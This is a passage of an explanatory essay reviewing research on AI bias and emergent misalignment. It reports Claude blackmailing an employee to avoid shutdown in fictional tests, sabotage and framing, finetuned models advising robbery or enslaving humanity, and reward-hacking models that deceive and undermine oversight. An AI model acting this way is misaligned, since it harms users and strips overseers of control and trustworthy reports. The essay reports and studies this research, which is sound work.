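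Much of what Jentzsch and colleagues call moral choice looks more like pleasantness. Their Don'ts include "rot" and "suppurate", which are disgusting but not wrong, and "damage" scored worse than "murder". The Dos averaged almost exactly zero, so the scores could rank verbs but did not mark the good ones as things to do. Choosing only verbs from the two extremes also makes a high correlation easier to get. In a small test with longer answers, the program did rank "Love your parents" above "Rob a bank" as good behaviour, and bread above a hamster as something to put in a toaster. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) reported that a newer language model captured moral norms better.

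Even this modest result is a problem for the argument from imitation. If machines learn contempt from text because people express it there, they should also learn disapproval of murder, which people express far more consistently. So imitation alone doesn't determine which of the two will influence a machine's behaviour. But neither a stored norm nor a stored stereotype is a disposition to act, and none of these programs had to act on either.

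### Assistants that pass the obvious tests

LLMs can act on what they have learned, at least by giving advice. Developers usually train them in two stages. The first produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly, and the second turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers.

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, but only some of the assistants, favoured the "we" group and disparaged other groups. This is good evidence that models learn hostility between groups by imitation, and that later training can reduce it.

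*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the bias that remains after such training. GPT-4 did very well on existing bias tests. For example, when a question did not give enough information to tell which of two people was at fault, it correctly declined to choose 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other assistants a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test. Each model received a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and had to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word.

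The scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. If a model assigns three of seven wedding words to Julia and six of seven office words to Ben, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, the models showed a bias on 19, though not always against the disadvantaged group. For instance, they tended to link gay people with positive words. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

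The task behind that answer gave the model no way to say that a word fitted neither group, and "black" and "white" are also colours with their own old associations. The bias was weaker when the test used African names instead. A model may also treat the list as a question about which words people usually put together, and the stereotyped answer would then be correct. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

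The researchers therefore also tested the models' decisions. In one scenario, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a young couple, Julia and Ben, and was then asked to choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. In another scenario, based on the résumé experiment that Caliskan and her colleagues had used, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. The models made significantly biased decisions on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but these biases were weaker than those in the word associations, and the models refused about a fifth of the requests.

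The bias depended largely on making the model choose between two people. When the researchers described one person at a time and allowed only yes or no, GPT-4 approved of female students studying science 91 per cent of the time and the humanities 100 per cent of the time. An employer might therefore see little bias when asking an assistant to assess applicants separately, but a lot when asking it to divide jobs among them.

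The researchers had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in a single prompt and found that each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. The associations may not cause the decisions, though, because GPT-4 had just written out its associations when it made the decision, and a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The link might have been weaker if the tasks had been done in separate conversations.

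The result still differs from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' finding that embedding tests are a poor guide to how a finished program will behave. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) point out in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* that studies that found no reliable link had measured bias inside the model. Bai and colleagues measured it in the model's answers, which are already a kind of behaviour. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast between open and indirect tests in other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

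This evidence supports the claim that inherited associations can influence a model's behaviour even after further training. But the behaviour here is a bias in close decisions, which does not suggest that GPT-4 aims to keep women out of management.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word test to four families of models with and without such reasoning. They used 15 of the stereotypes and ran the test 50 times for each.

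| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT figures come from two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. For Llama, the researchers only asked the model to think step by step. Claude and Gemini provide the best comparison, because a setting turned reasoning on or off within each model. Bias fell by more than two thirds in Claude and barely changed in Gemini. Reasoning evidently doesn't remove bias by itself, and its effect may depend on how each company trained its models to use it.

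The largest drops were for stereotypes widely recognised as harmful, such as the one linking Black people with guilt. Reasoning made almost no difference to the results for skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

Apsel and Jones also tested words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside positive or negative words. "Cause" tends to appear with words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" with words like "peace" and "health". Reasoning did not reduce these associations. The models had apparently kept the associations they had learned from text but stopped using some of those that amounted to social stereotypes. This resembles what Narayanan had recommended for word embeddings in 2016. Alternatively, the reasoning models could simply have recognised a bias test. The two experiments measured word associations, so they don't show whether reasoning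 would also have made decisions about jobs fairer.

### Bad advice and villains

Better evidence about harmful aims came from an accidental discovery in 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes recommended enslaving humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

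Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then trained separate copies of the model on the correct and incorrect answers and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. For example, one trained on bad advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

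To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns, or features. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one. Strengthening the feature with the greatest effect made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In a large collection of human text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

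Their explanation is that a model learns from human text to simulate many kinds of character. Someone who gives dangerously bad advice about brakes is more likely to be a villain than a helpful expert. Training on such advice therefore makes the model more likely to simulate a villain, including a villain's views on robbery and world domination.

This is the best support so far for the claim that models can inherit something like harmful aims, since one pattern affected behaviour on many subjects. But the villain does not reflect the character of the people who wrote the text. Novelists, for example, write about murderers without wanting to kill anyone. If models imitate characters, they could end up worse or better than nearly everyone who contributed to their training data.

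Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly misaligned until the researchers trained it on incorrect advice. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Because so little training can switch the tendency on or off, it is not very stable, though it would still be harmful while it lasted.

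*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that emergent misalignment depends on what a model has already learned. A model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how badly the model would answer particular questions afterwards.

### Can human-written text do it alone?

AI wrote the harmful advice in these experiments. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether human writing would have the same effect. They produced emergent misalignment in four openly available models and identified features that controlled it. Then they searched a million web pages for the ones that activated the features most strongly. Many of these pages were about villains, domination and abuse, and some merely had a mocking tone.

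For three of the features, they took 1,000 of the best-matching pages and had an AI write a question that each page could answer. Each question and its page became a training example. They removed leftover web formatting but kept the content and tone. In a second version, an AI used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the highest rates of misaligned answers for one model, Gemma 3 27B.

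| Further training | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly harmful medical advice, written by AI | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human-written pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| AI-written answers inspired by those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. The AI-written answers misaligned it more, and their subject matter contributed, because similar answers inspired by random pages produced a misalignment rate of only 4.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues had also found that ordinary human writing produced broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

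This counts against the simple idea that a machine learns to behave badly from text about bad people. Human text may still play a part, because the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of it and presumably learned about villains there. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the further training may connect an existing character to the role of the assistant. A web page about a tyrant shows the model that tyrants exist, whereas an assistant's harmful answer to a user's question shows the model that it is supposed to be one. Testing where the character comes from would require removing such pages before the first stage of training, which the researchers could not afford to do.

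### Teaching a model why

If a model can take on the wrong character, training might also give it a better one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to do this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests. In one test, Claude handled a company's email and learned that an employee who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude sometimes blackmailed him. In two other tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

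The researchers considered whether something in Claude's later training had mistakenly rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. In an unfamiliar situation, the model therefore relied on what it had learned from human text. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in stories. In support of this explanation, they found that Claude misbehaved more in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

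They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
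| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The AI did the right thing in a situation much like the test in every example behind the 15 per cent, but these examples barely helped until the researchers added reasons, which helped a great deal. The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in the advice examples never faced temptation itself. It also improved results on a broader assessment of Claude's behaviour, which makes it less likely that the model had just memorised how to pass the test. The quality of the advice also mattered. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour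 rose to 19 per cent.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories did not involve blackmail. Tice and colleagues had found something similar when they added good examples to a model's first stage of training.

If Anthropic is right about the cause, these results support the claim that models can inherit bad conduct from human text. They undermine the conclusion that imitation makes misalignment inevitable, because the material researchers used to make blackmail rarer also depended on human writing. AI wrote the stories and the advice, but it used abilities learned from human text and was guided by a document that people wrote.

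The evidence comes from a company testing its own models in invented situations, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests would miss. They also do not claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. Wang and colleagues found that models they had trained to cheat on programming problems became more deceptive and more likely to undermine human oversight. A model can learn to cheat without any human example to copy, because cheating earns a higher score.
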